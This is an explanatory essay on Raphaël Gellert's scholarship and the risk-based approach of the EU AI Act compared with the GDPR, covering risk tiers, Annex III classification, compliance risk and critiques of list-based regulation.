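# Raphaël Gellert on the risk-based approach in the EU AI Act

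## The AI Act's risk levels and the meaning of "risk-based"

Raphaël Gellert is a legal scholar who studies how European Union law uses the idea of risk. He completed his doctorate in 2017 at LSTS, a research group on law, science, technology and society at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, with a thesis on the risk-based approach to data protection law. He then held a postdoctoral post at Tilburg University and is now an assistant professor at Radboud University in Nijmegen.

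Most of Gellert's writing on risk concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on the processing of personal data, including his book *The risk-based approach to data protection* (2020). *The role of the risk-based approach in the General data protection Regulation* (2021), subtitled "Business as usual?", compares the GDPR with the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. He asks what purpose the word "risk" serves in the AI Act. A legislator can use the word to name the danger that the law should control, to decide how heavy each duty should be, or to leave part of that decision to the organisations that have to comply.

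The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*. It imposes duties on providers, who develop AI systems or place them on the market, and on deployers, who use them. The number of duties depends mainly on the risk level the Act assigns to the system.

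### The four levels

Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices outright. One is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and treats them worse because of the score.

High-risk systems are lawful, but only if they meet mandatory requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is an example. It counts as high-risk because recruitment appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas and uses. (A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, so providers do not yet have to meet them.)

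For chatbots, the Act usually requires only that people be told they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters and the AI in video games fall into the remaining group, for which the Act sets no duties tied to risk. The European Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU in this group.

The Commission draws the four levels as a pyramid. The Act contains no pyramid and names only one level, high risk, so readers have to infer the others from its structure. Some scholars doubt that "limited risk", the usual name for the chatbot's level, is a level at all. *Rebuilding the pyramid* (Gasiola, 2025) starts from the premise that every system should fall into exactly one risk level, and that the level should determine which rules apply. The transparency duties do not work this way. A chatbot that screens job applicants can be high-risk and still has to tell them that it is a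 machine. Each transparency duty also has its own trigger, so a system that talks to people but generates no images or video only has to tell them that it is a machine.

Gasiola therefore replaces limited risk with a level that the pyramid omits, for systems that fall under Annex III but pose no significant risk in their actual use. These systems are exempt from the high-risk requirements, but their providers still have some paperwork to do.

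Official usage also varies. The Commission's current page uses "transparency risk", while the Council keeps "limited risk". *Risk levels*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, groups customer service chatbots with spam filters among applications that present no particular risks. Gasiola seems to have the stronger argument. The label doesn't change anyone's duties, but it matters for reading the Act, because the duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine depends on what the system does, not on how much risk someone has found in it.

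### Risk as an object and risk as a measure

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, trace this to a technical approach that presupposes calculation, and note a similar definition in EU product safety law. Under the Act's definition, a slight harm that happens often may amount to as much risk as a grave harm that happens rarely. The Act gives no method for combining the two factors, but it limits the relevant harms to those affecting health, safety and fundamental rights, meaning the rights in the EU Charter, such as non-discrimination and a fair trial.

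Specialists divide work on risk into two steps. *The European risk-based approaches* (De Gregorio and Dunn, 2022) describes risk assessment as the scientific, quantitative work of measuring a risk, and risk management as the policy work of deciding what to do about it. For the CV-sorting software, assessment could mean estimating how often it would wrongly reject qualified women and how badly that would harm them. Management would then mean deciding whether to accept those errors, retrain the software or abandon it.

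The second step requires a choice that measurement cannot settle. A regulator might want to eliminate a risk, bring it down to a tolerable level, reduce it until the cost becomes unbearable, or balance it against the cost of regulating. De Gregorio and Dunn think the EU's digital laws take the last approach. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act's levels as risk-management decisions that the legislator has already made. In their reading, the Act avoids the risk of prohibited practices by banning them, reduces the risk of high-risk systems through requirements, and accepts whatever risk remains in other systems.

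Risk regulation is different from a risk-based approach. Risk regulation is law that exists to control a risk, as with rules on chemical hazards or unsafe products. A risk-based approach uses risk to decide where regulation should be strict and where it can be light. De Gregorio and Dunn take this distinction from the legal scholar Claudia Quelle and note that a single law can do both.

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) uses the example of EU meat inspection, which is both risk regulation and risk-based. It is risk regulation because the rules exist to control a risk to public health from bacteria such as salmonella. It is also risk-based because farmers and abattoirs share information about their animals, and an animal or carcass that shows signs of risk undergoes further examination. Gasiola and colleagues observe that the AI Act is both as well. It addresses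 the harm that AI systems may do, and it sets duties according to the level of risk.

Fry places the rise of the second idea in 1990s Britain, amid complaints that over-regulation was burdening industry. Part of its appeal was that regulators with too little time and money could concentrate on the firms whose failures would matter most and leave the others more freedom. Regulators mainly used risk to decide where to focus, whereas in the AI Act it also determines which legal duties exist.

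Fry also finds no agreement among scholars or officials on what makes a regime "risk-based". Such regimes share a set of tasks, which she takes from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, but the label does not specify who must carry them out. The tasks are to decide who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, then assess the risks, sort them into categories and attach rules or resources to each category.

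### Who assesses the risk

The GDPR gives much of this work to the organisation that processes the data. A company that wants to analyse its customers' purchases, for example, must judge how likely and how severe the risks to those customers' rights are, choose safeguards to match, and be able to prove that the safeguards suffice. If it concludes that a high risk is likely, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a documented study of the risks and remedies, before it starts. The law makes a few of these decisions itself, such as always requiring an impact assessment for large-scale monitoring of public areas, but the company makes the rest and is accountable for them.

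Under the AI Act, a company that builds CV-sorting software starts by checking the list in Annex III, because the legislator has already judged that recruitment software is risky. The proposed Act contained criteria for judging how risky a use is, but they were meant to guide the Commission when it updated that list.

De Gregorio and Dunn call the GDPR a bottom-up law and the AI Act a top-down one. They place the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, between the two. The DSA sorts companies into categories in advance and puts the strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but it also requires those platforms to assess the risks of their own services.

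Under a bottom-up law, the safeguards can fit the case, but the organisation that profits from the processing also judges its dangers. A top-down law treats everyone on the list alike and lets a company know its position early. But the legislator has to assess risk in the abstract, and, as Gasiola points out, such an assessment cannot account for every feature of a particular system or the setting in which people will use it.

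The contrast is one of degree. De Gregorio and Dunn acknowledge this for high-risk systems, whose providers must run their own risk management system, but they think providers have little discretion because the Act also prescribes in detail what that system must contain. Gasiola thinks they overstate the contrast for prohibited practices. They describe the list in Article 5 as independent of any later assessment by providers or users, but the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely, and someone has to assess that for each system.

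Dunn and De Gregorio, in *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, report that some commentators doubt the approach is risk-based at all, because the legislator does most of the assessing. They concede that the proposed Act relies less than the GDPR on the diligence of the companies it regulates, but answer that both laws aim for proportionality, meaning burdens no heavier than the danger warrants. That is a fair reply, though many laws aim to be proportionate, so it makes "risk-based" a rather uninformative description.

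There is also disagreement about whether the GDPR is risk-based. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* presents it as a "rights-based" law, from which the AI Act departs to the detriment of human rights. The two descriptions are compatible up to a point, because people keep their rights under the GDPR even when the risk is low, and an organisation's duties grow with the risk.

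### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act

Gellert's 2021 article and both papers by De Gregorio and Dunn discuss the Commission's proposal. The enacted text differs from the proposal in several places that concern risk.

| | Proposal of April 2021 | Act of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "risk" | None in Article 3, the list of definitions | Article 3(2): probability of harm combined with its severity |
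| Uses listed in Annex III | Always high-risk | High-risk unless the system poses no significant risk of harm (Article 6(3)) |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | Article 27: a duty for public bodies and some private deployers |
| General-purpose AI models | No specific rules | Chapter V: duties for providers, with more for models that pose systemic risk |

The whole 2021 proposal was built around levels of risk, but it did not define risk, so readers had no general statement of what the levels measured. The 2024 text defines risk in terms of probability and severity, a formula that is difficult to apply to rights.

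Article 6(3) shifts some of the risk assessment from the legislator to the company. Under the proposal, as Gasiola explains, a provider only had to check whether its system matched a use in Annex III, and it could not contest the result by pointing to the circumstances. The European Parliament and the Council both wanted to add the condition that the system be likely to cause significant risk. Under the final text, a listed system is instead high-risk unless the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. Providers that use it must document their reasoning and register the system. De Gregorio and Dunn wrote in 2022 that the risk categories were "set in stone", which describes the proposal better than the Act, since the Act adopts part of the GDPR's method.

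The fundamental rights impact assessment supports the same conclusion. Some organisations must set out whom a system will affect and how it could harm them before first using certain high-risk systems. These organisations are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. *Harmonising risk assessments for high-risk AI systems* groups this assessment with other risk-based tools, including the GDPR's data protection impact assessment.

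The rules on general-purpose models follow a different logic because such a model can perform many tasks and underlie many systems, so it has no single use for a legislator to list. The Commission ties systemic risk to how capable a model is and how widely people use it. Gasiola accordingly treats these rules as running alongside the risk levels. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the new category inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach.

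The lists also changed during the negotiations. The number of prohibited practices rose from four in the proposal to eight in the 2024 Act. In 2022, De Gregorio and Dunn gave emotion recognition, software that infers what people feel from their faces or voices, as an example of limited risk. The Act banned it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and put other uses on the high-risk list.

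## Gellert's writings on risk, from data protection to the proposed AI Act

Gellert's account of risk starts from an oddity in Article 35 of the GDPR, the provision on data protection impact assessments. An organisation must carry out an assessment when its planned data processing is likely to pose a "high risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons", a phrase wide enough to cover free speech or fair treatment at work. But it must then assess the impact of the processing "on the protection of personal data", which is much narrower. Most of the GDPR's other duties are similarly narrow. For example, an organisation must collect no more data than it needs and use the data only for compatible purposes.

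Claudia Quelle noticed the mismatch in 2015 and thought it might mean that following data protection principles and reducing risks to people's rights are separate tasks. In *Why the GDPR Risk-Based Approach is About Compliance Risk*, Gellert (2017) wrote that if they were, it would be unclear what part the rights play in the assessment and how the assessment differs from the older practice of checking that an organisation obeys the law.

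### Compliance risk

He answers that the GDPR is about compliance risk. On this view, an organisation that carries out an impact assessment estimates how likely its processing is to break the GDPR and how serious the breach would be, rather than directly estimating how likely it is to violate someone's fundamental rights. Violations of rights are consequences of the breach. The organisation has to consider what people stand to lose at the next step, risk management, when it decides whether to go ahead. Gellert finds some support in the GDPR's preamble, which gives better compliance as the purpose of impact assessments.

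Suppose a company runs an app in which people with migraine record their attacks and medication. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and the company has set a limit of twelve months. Its deletion software clears the main database but misses the backup copies, so old health records accumulate there. In the assessment, the company asks how likely the app is to breach the storage rule and how serious the breach is. The app is already in breach, and the breach involves years of records from thousands of people. The company then considers the possible consequences. If the backups leaked, an employer might learn of an applicant's condition and turn her down, which would affect her privacy and her right not to suffer discrimination. The company uses this assessment to decide whether to repair the backups, stop making them or close the app.

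If the same fault occurred in an app that stores chess scores, a breach would be just as likely but much less harmful. The company would still have to fix the fault, but it could reasonably put less effort into checking that it never returned.

One attraction of this account is that a company can check whether its deletion process misses backups, whereas it has little idea how likely a particular user is to lose a job. The account is less convincing when harm occurs without a breach. Even if the app follows every rule and shares records with researchers only when users agree, the research might lead insurers to charge people with migraine more.

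Gellert has a partial answer to such cases, because he thinks possible violations of rights help determine what compliance means in practice. The GDPR requires safeguards that suit the risks to people's rights, so a company that foresees the insurers' reaction may have to do more before it counts as compliant. This makes the account a little circular, because the risk to rights helps set the standard and falling short of the standard creates the risk. A company can probably still work through a real case, but it has to judge harm to rights as well as check the rules.

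In *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), Gellert states the link more directly, writing that lower compliance means more serious consequences for people's rights. He presents this as contradicting those who want to keep compliance and risk strictly separate. He also observes that scholars had debated the risk-based approach at length without discussing the notion of risk itself.

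The article nevertheless ends by playing down definitions. Gellert considers how the GDPR defines risk "somewhat irrelevant" and argues that the method an organisation uses and the type of risk at work in it matter most. If two consultants accepted the same definition, but one checked the migraine app against the GDPR article by article and the other asked users what they would fear from a leak, they would probably identify different dangers. Gellert was writing about data protection, but the warning is also relevant to the AI Act because the Act leaves the method open.

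Gellert had been more uneasy about joining risk to rights while the GDPR was still a proposal. *A risk to a right?*, which he wrote with Niels van Dijk and Kjetil Rommetveit, treats the phrase "risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects" as a sign of a wider move away from classical legal practice. The three warn that merging risks and rights could change the meaning of both in ways that are hard to predict. A court normally decides whether or not someone has violated a right, while a risk can be larger or smaller. Compliance risk seems to limit this problem, because the company estimates its chance of breaking a rule without changing the rule itself.

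### From command and control to meta regulation

The 2020 book places compliance risk in a broader theory of how law, regulation and risk relate. Gellert describes traditional data protection law as "command and control" regulation, in which the state sets rules and punishes those who break them. In his view, the complaints that led to the GDPR were largely the standard ones against such regulation. Critics of command and control often object that the rules are rigid and quickly become outdated, and that firms comply with them only formally.

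The alternative is meta regulation, in which the state supervises how organisations regulate themselves. A company has to find its own weak points, choose remedies and show the regulator that they work. Gellert treats the risk-based approach as a special version of meta regulation that gives organisations more responsibility for complying with data protection law and uses risk management as the tool. For the migraine app, the legislator has already banned keeping data longer than necessary, but the company decides how to build its deletion software and how often to test it.

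The GDPR is therefore only a partial form of meta regulation. According to Gellert, a full version would have used what he calls a "data protection risk" instead of compliance risk. The practical difference seems to be who sets the standards. The GDPR gives companies considerable freedom over how they comply with its principles, but does not let them choose those principles.

In *The risk-based approach in practice*, a chapter of the book, Gellert concedes that the approach, meant to solve old problems, also creates new ones. Some concern the techniques for assessing and managing risk, and others concern the collaboration between regulators and the organisations they regulate. With the migraine app, for example, that collaboration could go wrong because the regulator can judge the company's assessment only if it understands the backups, and the company has little reason to point out their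 faults.

Quelle has a similar worry. In *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), she examines whether the law can get organisations beyond "tick-box" compliance. She accepts that the risk-based approach may strengthen the protection of rights, but only if organisations are willing and able to work out for themselves what good compliance requires.

### The dispute between rights-based and risk-based regulation

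Many critics reject the premise that the protection of a right should vary with risk. Before the Commission published its AI proposal, the digital rights campaign group Access Now argued that human rights are "non-negotiable", that nobody may balance them against companies' interests, and that organisations must respect them whatever the level of risk. It also argued, on more practical grounds, that companies developing products would have an interest in playing down the dangers. Access Now wanted a rights-based AI law modelled on the GDPR, which it did not regard as fundamentally risk-based. It considered the parts of the GDPR that do involve risk assessment "highly problematic".

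Daniel Leufer and Fanny Hidvegi take the same view of the AI Act in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. They add that the damage may spread beyond the EU, because other countries often model their laws on EU legislation, a tendency known as the Brussels effect.

This objection plainly applies to one version of the risk-based approach. In *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law* (2016), Gellert described a proposal to replace the traditional data protection principles with an analysis of each operation's benefits and harms. Its supporters thought the principles could not cope with profiling and big data. Under such a law, the company behind the migraine app could keep its records indefinitely if it concluded that the benefits outweighed the harms.

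Gellert replies that the GDPR did not adopt this version. As Gellert reads it, the legislator followed the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, and limited the risk-based approach to matters of compliance. The principles apply in every situation, and risk affects only what an organisation does to ensure it respects them. The chess app, for example, has to delete its old scores even though keeping them would harm hardly anyone.

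Quelle (2017) argues in *The 'Risk Revolution' in EU Data Protection Law* that the law cannot make organisations adjust their compliance measures to risk and still maintain that their legal obligations remain the same. If the chess company may test its deletion software once a year while the migraine company must test it every month, the two have different duties in substance, even if their legal obligations are nominally the same. Quelle seems to be right, but Gellert's reply still holds in a more modest form, in which every organisation has minimum obligations and risk adds to them.

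That is still a fairly good answer to the argument from principle. A right with a fixed minimum does not disappear when the risk is low. Legislators can also write a risk-based law that does not allow rights to be traded away. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) points out that risk-based laws differ in how much weight they give rights and whether they allow compromises. It is a weaker answer to the argument about incentives, because a company that assesses its own compliance saves money by judging itself leniently, even if the risk is called a compliance risk.

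The reply depends on the GDPR's wide reach, so it does not carry over to the AI Act as a whole. The GDPR's principles bind nearly every organisation that processes personal data, so there is always a rule to comply with. The AI Act's mandatory requirements, however, cover only high-risk systems, as Recital 66 in its preamble confirms. Suppose the migraine company adds an AI feature that picks articles for its users to read, and the feature is not high-risk. The company can't breach requirements that do not apply to it, so it has no compliance risk to assess under them, even if the feature serves some groups of users badly.

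Gellert's reasoning fits the high-risk group much better. According to the same recital, the requirements are necessary to mitigate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider of CV-sorting software could reason as the migraine company did. It would estimate how likely it is to fall short of the data quality requirements and treat discrimination against applicants as the consequence. A provider that wrongly claims the Article 6(3) exemption for a listed system would also be in breach, so claiming the exemption carries its own compliance risk. But companies still have less to assess than in Gellert's account, because the legislator drew up the list.

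People keep their rights under other laws, as a defender of the AI Act could point out. The GDPR would still protect the health records that the article-picking feature uses, and EU discrimination law does not depend on the Act's risk levels. This makes the gap smaller than Access Now's language suggests, but for most AI systems the minimum comes from outside the AI Act. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* also criticises the Commission on this point, saying that its original proposal emphasised fundamental rights but failed to build them adequately into its model of risk. It credits the European Parliament with securing the impact assessment in the final text. That assessment covers only high-risk systems, so it does not supply a general minimum either.

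### The 2021 article on the proposed AI Act

Gellert turned to the proposed AI Act in an article in the November 2021 issue of the *Journal of Ethics and Legal Technologies*. *Identity and Citizenship in the Algorithmic Society* (Gorgoni, 2021), the introduction to that issue, summarises and quotes the article, and the account of Gellert's views below relies on it.

The central comparison is between how the proposed AI Act and the GDPR use risk. The proposed Act sets a risk threshold and regulates systems above it, while the GDPR uses risk to determine how intense compliance measures have to be. The difference matters most for systems close to the threshold. A small change in estimated risk can take a company from no requirements to all of them under the proposed Act, while under the GDPR it would normally mean somewhat more or less work.

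Gorgoni also reports that the two laws measure risk differently. Under the GDPR, an organisation uses the properties of the processing as a proxy for the extent of the risk. The migraine app would attract attention because it handles health data on a large scale, before anyone had shown that a user had come to harm. The AI proposal emphasises the harms that people experience or might experience. For example, its criteria for adding uses to Annex III directed the Commission to consider, among other things, whether a use had already caused harm.

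Gellert thinks that interpretation can narrow the gap, particularly if lawyers read the proposal in light of some of its recitals. He argues that both laws deal with risks to fundamental rights, which are much harder to analyse scientifically and quantitatively than other risks. An engineer can test how often a machine part fails, but there is no comparable test for how much dignity or fair treatment a person has lost. Gellert therefore considers a qualitative and evaluative approach to such risks necessary under both laws. Gasiola and colleagues cite him on the possible contradiction in measuring the value of a right, and on the idea that risk determines which rules apply. The contradiction is close to Access Now's complaint. Rights exist partly to stop people from trading them against cost or convenience, and measuring a right's value makes such trades possible.

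Gorgoni reports Gellert's view that, on a careful reading, the proposed AI Act and the GDPR are less sharply opposed than they first appear. At first glance the proposal looks like command and control, a model the GDPR had partly left behind, with rigid compliance where the GDPR is flexible. Gellert's view seems plausible for high-risk systems, because a provider that has to judge whether its software endangers fair treatment must use discretion even when the law prescribes the steps.

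Gellert criticises the high-risk category more sharply. He asks whether the Commission, when it decides which systems to list as high-risk, should be "risk averse" and accept wrongly including some harmless ones, or "risk friendly" and accept missing some dangerous ones. Companies bear most of the burden when the list is too long, and the people whom the systems affect bear it when the list is too short. What counts as high risk, he writes, is "context-dependent and therefore susceptible to change through time". It also depends on the regulator's appetite for risk. So the list reflects both a finding about which systems are dangerous and a political choice about which mistakes to tolerate. The exemption that the legislator added in 2024 can release a harmless system from the list but cannot add a dangerous one that the list omits.

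Gellert considers the proposal rather risk-friendly because it used high risk as the trigger for regulation. He contrasts it with other EU laws that deal with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. To take an example that is not his, EU law requires every toy, even one that nobody would think dangerous, to meet essential safety requirements before it goes on sale.

He argues that the Commission could have similarly required all AI systems to meet "a minimum or essential level of health, safety, and fundamental rights protection". Companies would have met this requirement through a quality management system, meaning their own documented procedures for designing and checking a product, rather than through the safety assessment. Gorgoni connects the idea with the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious possible harm before the evidence is conclusive.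 The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had recommended that the future law follow that principle. Gellert had explored it in earlier work as an alternative way of handling risk in data protection law.

The evidence is mixed on the question in the title of Gellert's article, "Business as usual?", and Gorgoni does not report a plain yes or no. Gellert writes that risk regulation "has become an inherent feature of the EU internal market", and *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* cites his article on the EU's long-standing use of risk in regulating industry. In that respect the proposal was ordinary. But on his account, it departed from EU practice by setting no minimum for systems below the high-risk threshold.

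The suggested minimum would also give the AI Act a set of duties that apply at every level of risk. The GDPR already has such duties, and the compliance-risk reply depends on them. The obvious objection is the burden, because most AI systems fall into the lowest risk group and even a light duty would reach a huge number of spam filters and video games. Recital 66 justifies the existing requirements by saying that no measure less restrictive of trade is reasonably available, which would be harder to say of paperwork for a spam filter. The strength of the objection depends on what the minimum contains. A short record of what a system does and who might be affected would take little work, but a full analysis of its effects on fundamental rights would be hard to justify for a video game. The legislator did not adopt such a general minimum in 2024.

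## Legal analysis of the Act's lists and of harm to fundamental rights

Since the legislator set no general minimum, a provider's duties under the AI Act depend almost entirely on which group its system falls into. Three systems can serve as examples. A ranking tool scores job applicants and shows the recruiter the highest scorers first. A formatting tool puts every CV into the same layout without scoring anyone. A pricing model sets car insurance premiums.

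Each could treat people unfairly. The ranking tool might mark down women who took a career break, and the formatting tool might drop a line about a foreign qualification. The pricing model might charge drivers more for living in a postcode where most residents belong to an ethnic minority.

The table gives each system an invented probability of harming a given person in a year and an invented severity on a scale from 0 to 10. Multiplying the two is the simplest way to apply the Act's definition of risk.

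| System | Probability (invented) | Severity (invented) | Product | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking tool | 2% | 6 | 0.12 | High-risk |
| Formatting tool | 0.5% | 2 | 0.01 | Probably exempt under Article 6(3) |
| Car insurance pricing | 5% | 4 | 0.20 | Not on the list |

### Classification step by step

A provider starts with the prohibitions in Article 5. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two on sexual material. None of the article's prohibitions covers hiring scores, CV layouts or insurance premiums as such.

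Under Article 6, a system can then become high-risk in two ways. One applies to an AI system that is itself a product under one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Software that reads medical scans is a typical example. None of the three systems is a product of this kind.

The other route is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, ranging from biometrics and education to border control and the courts. The employment area includes analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the ranking tool is high-risk. The essential services area includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not of car insurance, so the pricing model is outside the list, whatever its effects.

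The formatting tool is harder to place. It handles job applications, so a cautious provider would assume that the employment area covers it and turn to the exemption in Article 6(3). Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the Act as it stood in July 2026, includes both the exemption and the duty to document its use. The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, and the Act names four kinds of work that can qualify:

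- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of something a person has already done
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review
- preparing for an assessment that falls under Annex III

Putting CVs into one layout looks like a narrow procedural task. The ranking tool could not qualify for the exemption even if its provider thought it harmless, because it evaluates people from their personal data, which is profiling. The four conditions concern a tool's role in a decision, not how much harm it does. A formatting tool that regularly lost foreign qualifications would still be doing a narrow task, but its provider could hardly claim that it posed no significant risk.

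If the pricing model turned out to be harmful, the Commission could consider adding car insurance to Annex III. Cabral explains in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* that Article 7 allows an addition only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk at least equals that of systems already on the list. Car insurance might count as an essential private service, though this is debatable. On the invented figures, it would meet the risk condition, since its 0.20 exceeds the ranking tool's 0.12. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection.

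Article 9 applies only to systems already classified as high-risk. The ranking tool's provider must identify and estimate the foreseeable risks, take measures against them and keep repeating the process, so that the remaining risk stays acceptable. The Act gives no figure for "acceptable". The insurer has no such duty. The GDPR may require a data protection impact assessment, but the AI Act does not require the insurer to make the estimate that would show whether its pricing model belongs on the list.

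The list and the estimate match for the ranking tool. They differ for the pricing model, which has the highest product but no high-risk duties, and slightly for the formatting tool, whose product is negligible but whose provider must still write an assessment and complete a registration.

### Uses that the lists catch or miss

Ebers attributes such mismatches to the Act's closed categories, which describe typical cases rather than the actual risk of a particular system. His examples include tools that find duplicates in a dataset or improve the wording of a text. These can fall under Annex III merely because of the sector in which people use them, and the provider then has to show that they are harmless. But health software that does not qualify as a medical device can escape the high-risk rules even if it affects patients' bodies or mental health.

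Ebers finds a similar weakness in the rules on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk. He objects that smaller models can be just as risky. He attributes the figure mainly to lobbying by France and Germany, which wanted to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

Ebers also complains that the Act does not weigh benefits against risks. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it. A hospital might therefore choose a neural network over a transparent program that makes more mistakes, even though nobody can fully explain the network. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows that choice. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider a use's likely benefits when it amends Annex III, but he wants benefit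 to be a separate criterion rather than one factor among many.

An industry association supported the 2024 study behind Ebers's article, and weighing benefits would often help companies, which is a reason for some caution. The medical example is still persuasive because the same patient bears the risk and gets the benefit. With the ranking tool, the recruiter saves time and the rejected applicant bears the harm, so it is much less obvious that the time saved should offset the harm.

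The list can also miss a whole field. *Risks Without Rights?* (Rangone and Megale, 2025) examines how public bodies use AI to make laws. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre approved an ordinance written with ChatGPT. Parliaments in Italy and Brazil use AI to group amendments with similar wording, and the EU has a system called Doris+ for sorting comments from public consultations. A sorting error could make a minority opinion look like the majority's, or hide an amendment that differs from similar ones by one important word.

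Annex III has an area for justice and democratic processes, but the uses it names concern courts, dispute resolution, elections and referendums. Rangone and Megale doubt that the area is wide enough to cover AI used to draft laws or sort comments. If they are right, the Commission cannot add these uses under Article 7, however harmful they prove, because it can add uses only within existing areas. A new area requires new legislation. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether the areas need extending.

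Rangone and Megale do not want everything in a parliament to count as high-risk. They see little threat to rights from software that transcribes debates, for example. They consider it unrealistic to rewrite the Act so soon after its adoption, so they prefer Commission guidelines and voluntary codes of conduct. These would be quick to introduce, but a parliament that saw no problem with its software could ignore a voluntary code.

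These criticisms support Gellert's view that what counts as high risk depends on context and changes over time. But Gellert thought the proposal accepted too much risk because it regulated only above a high threshold, whereas Ebers thinks the Act regulates too much in some cases and too little in others.

### A general test, and the case for keeping the list

Cabral argues that a general test would have served better than a list. Each provider would assess its own system and classify it according to the result. The uses now in Annex III would still be presumed high-risk, so a ranking tool would be classified as high-risk unless its provider showed that it met the criteria of Article 6(3). The insurer would also have to assess its pricing model, even though Annex III does not list car insurance.

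Cabral suggests adapting the fundamental rights impact assessment to serve as the test. That would take some work, because deployers now carry out the assessment, and they know whom a system will affect. A provider deciding on a classification may not yet know who its customers are.

Two good arguments support using a list. One is legal certainty, because a small firm can read Annex III and get a rough idea of whether its system is high-risk without hiring anyone to estimate probabilities. The other is that a list leaves firms less room to judge themselves leniently.

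Cabral answers the first argument by looking at certainty over several years. A company that spends four years developing a product wants to know what rules will apply at the end, and a closed list is more likely than a flexible test to need amending as technology changes. Cabral's example is general-purpose models, for which the legislator created a new category during the negotiations. This is a fair point about future law, but it is less helpful to a firm that wants an answer today, because a self-assessment is only the firm's opinion until a regulator or court agrees.

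The answer to the objection about leniency is stronger. The presumption would keep roughly the present level of protection for listed uses. No high-risk duties now apply to unlisted systems, so even a lenient self-assessment would leave people no worse off. Cabral adds that firms close to the line would have a reason to add safeguards, whereas a firm whose system is not on a closed list has no such reason. The main drawback, as with Gellert's suggested minimum, is the burden on makers of harmless systems.

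Ebers says less about leniency. He wants classification to depend more on the specific case, and he expects Commission guidelines and amendments to Annex III to bring the Act closer to that. But the more a classification depends on the details of a system, the more the Commission has to rely on the provider for those details. Rangone and Megale also praise case-by-case assessment but say little about the incentive problem.

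The critics have therefore shown that a list is not enough, but not that the Act could do without one. Even Cabral keeps Annex III as a presumption and advises against amending the Act immediately, because companies have already planned around it. On this view, it would be better to wait for a review that finds the eight areas too narrow. The test would still divide systems into those with high-risk duties and those without, whereas the minimum that Gellert suggested would apply to every system.

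### Probability and severity of harm to a right

A general test would need someone to estimate the risk. To replace the ranking tool's invented 2% with a real figure, an engineer would first have to decide what to count. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a probability depends on the event being measured. The formatting tool has a 0.5% chance of harming any one applicant, but if 1,000 people apply, the chance that it harms at least one of them is over 99%. By that measure, all three systems are almost certain to harm someone.

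Discrimination is especially hard to measure because it depends on whom the errors affect. Suppose the ranking tool wrongly rejects 20 out of 1,000 applicants. If the errors are random, the tool is inaccurate but may not discriminate. If all 20 errors affect the 40 applicants who have a disability, half of that group lose their chance of an interview. The overall probability of wrongful rejection is 2% in both cases. Ebers argues more generally that risk analysis tends to be based on the average citizen, so even immense harm to a few individuals can be dismissed.

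Some differences between groups are lawful. A call centre in Paris may require fluent French if the work demands it, even though this excludes foreign-born applicants more often than others. An engineer therefore can't count cases of discrimination until a lawyer has decided which differences are justified.

Small samples also make the probability uncertain. If the engineer tries the tool on 50 qualified women and it wrongly rejects none, a simple count gives a probability of zero, but a cautious statistician would say only that it is probably below about 6%. With a severity of 6, the product could then be anything from 0 to roughly 0.35, or almost three times the figure in the table.

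The severity of harm to fundamental rights has no natural unit. Money can measure harm to some rights, such as the right to property, and courts sometimes award it for harm to others. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data to a third country. But the Commission concluded in 2021 that it could not express the AI Act's effects on fundamental rights in money. A rejected job applicant may also care more about the insult than the lost salary, and two applicants may feel the same rejection differently.

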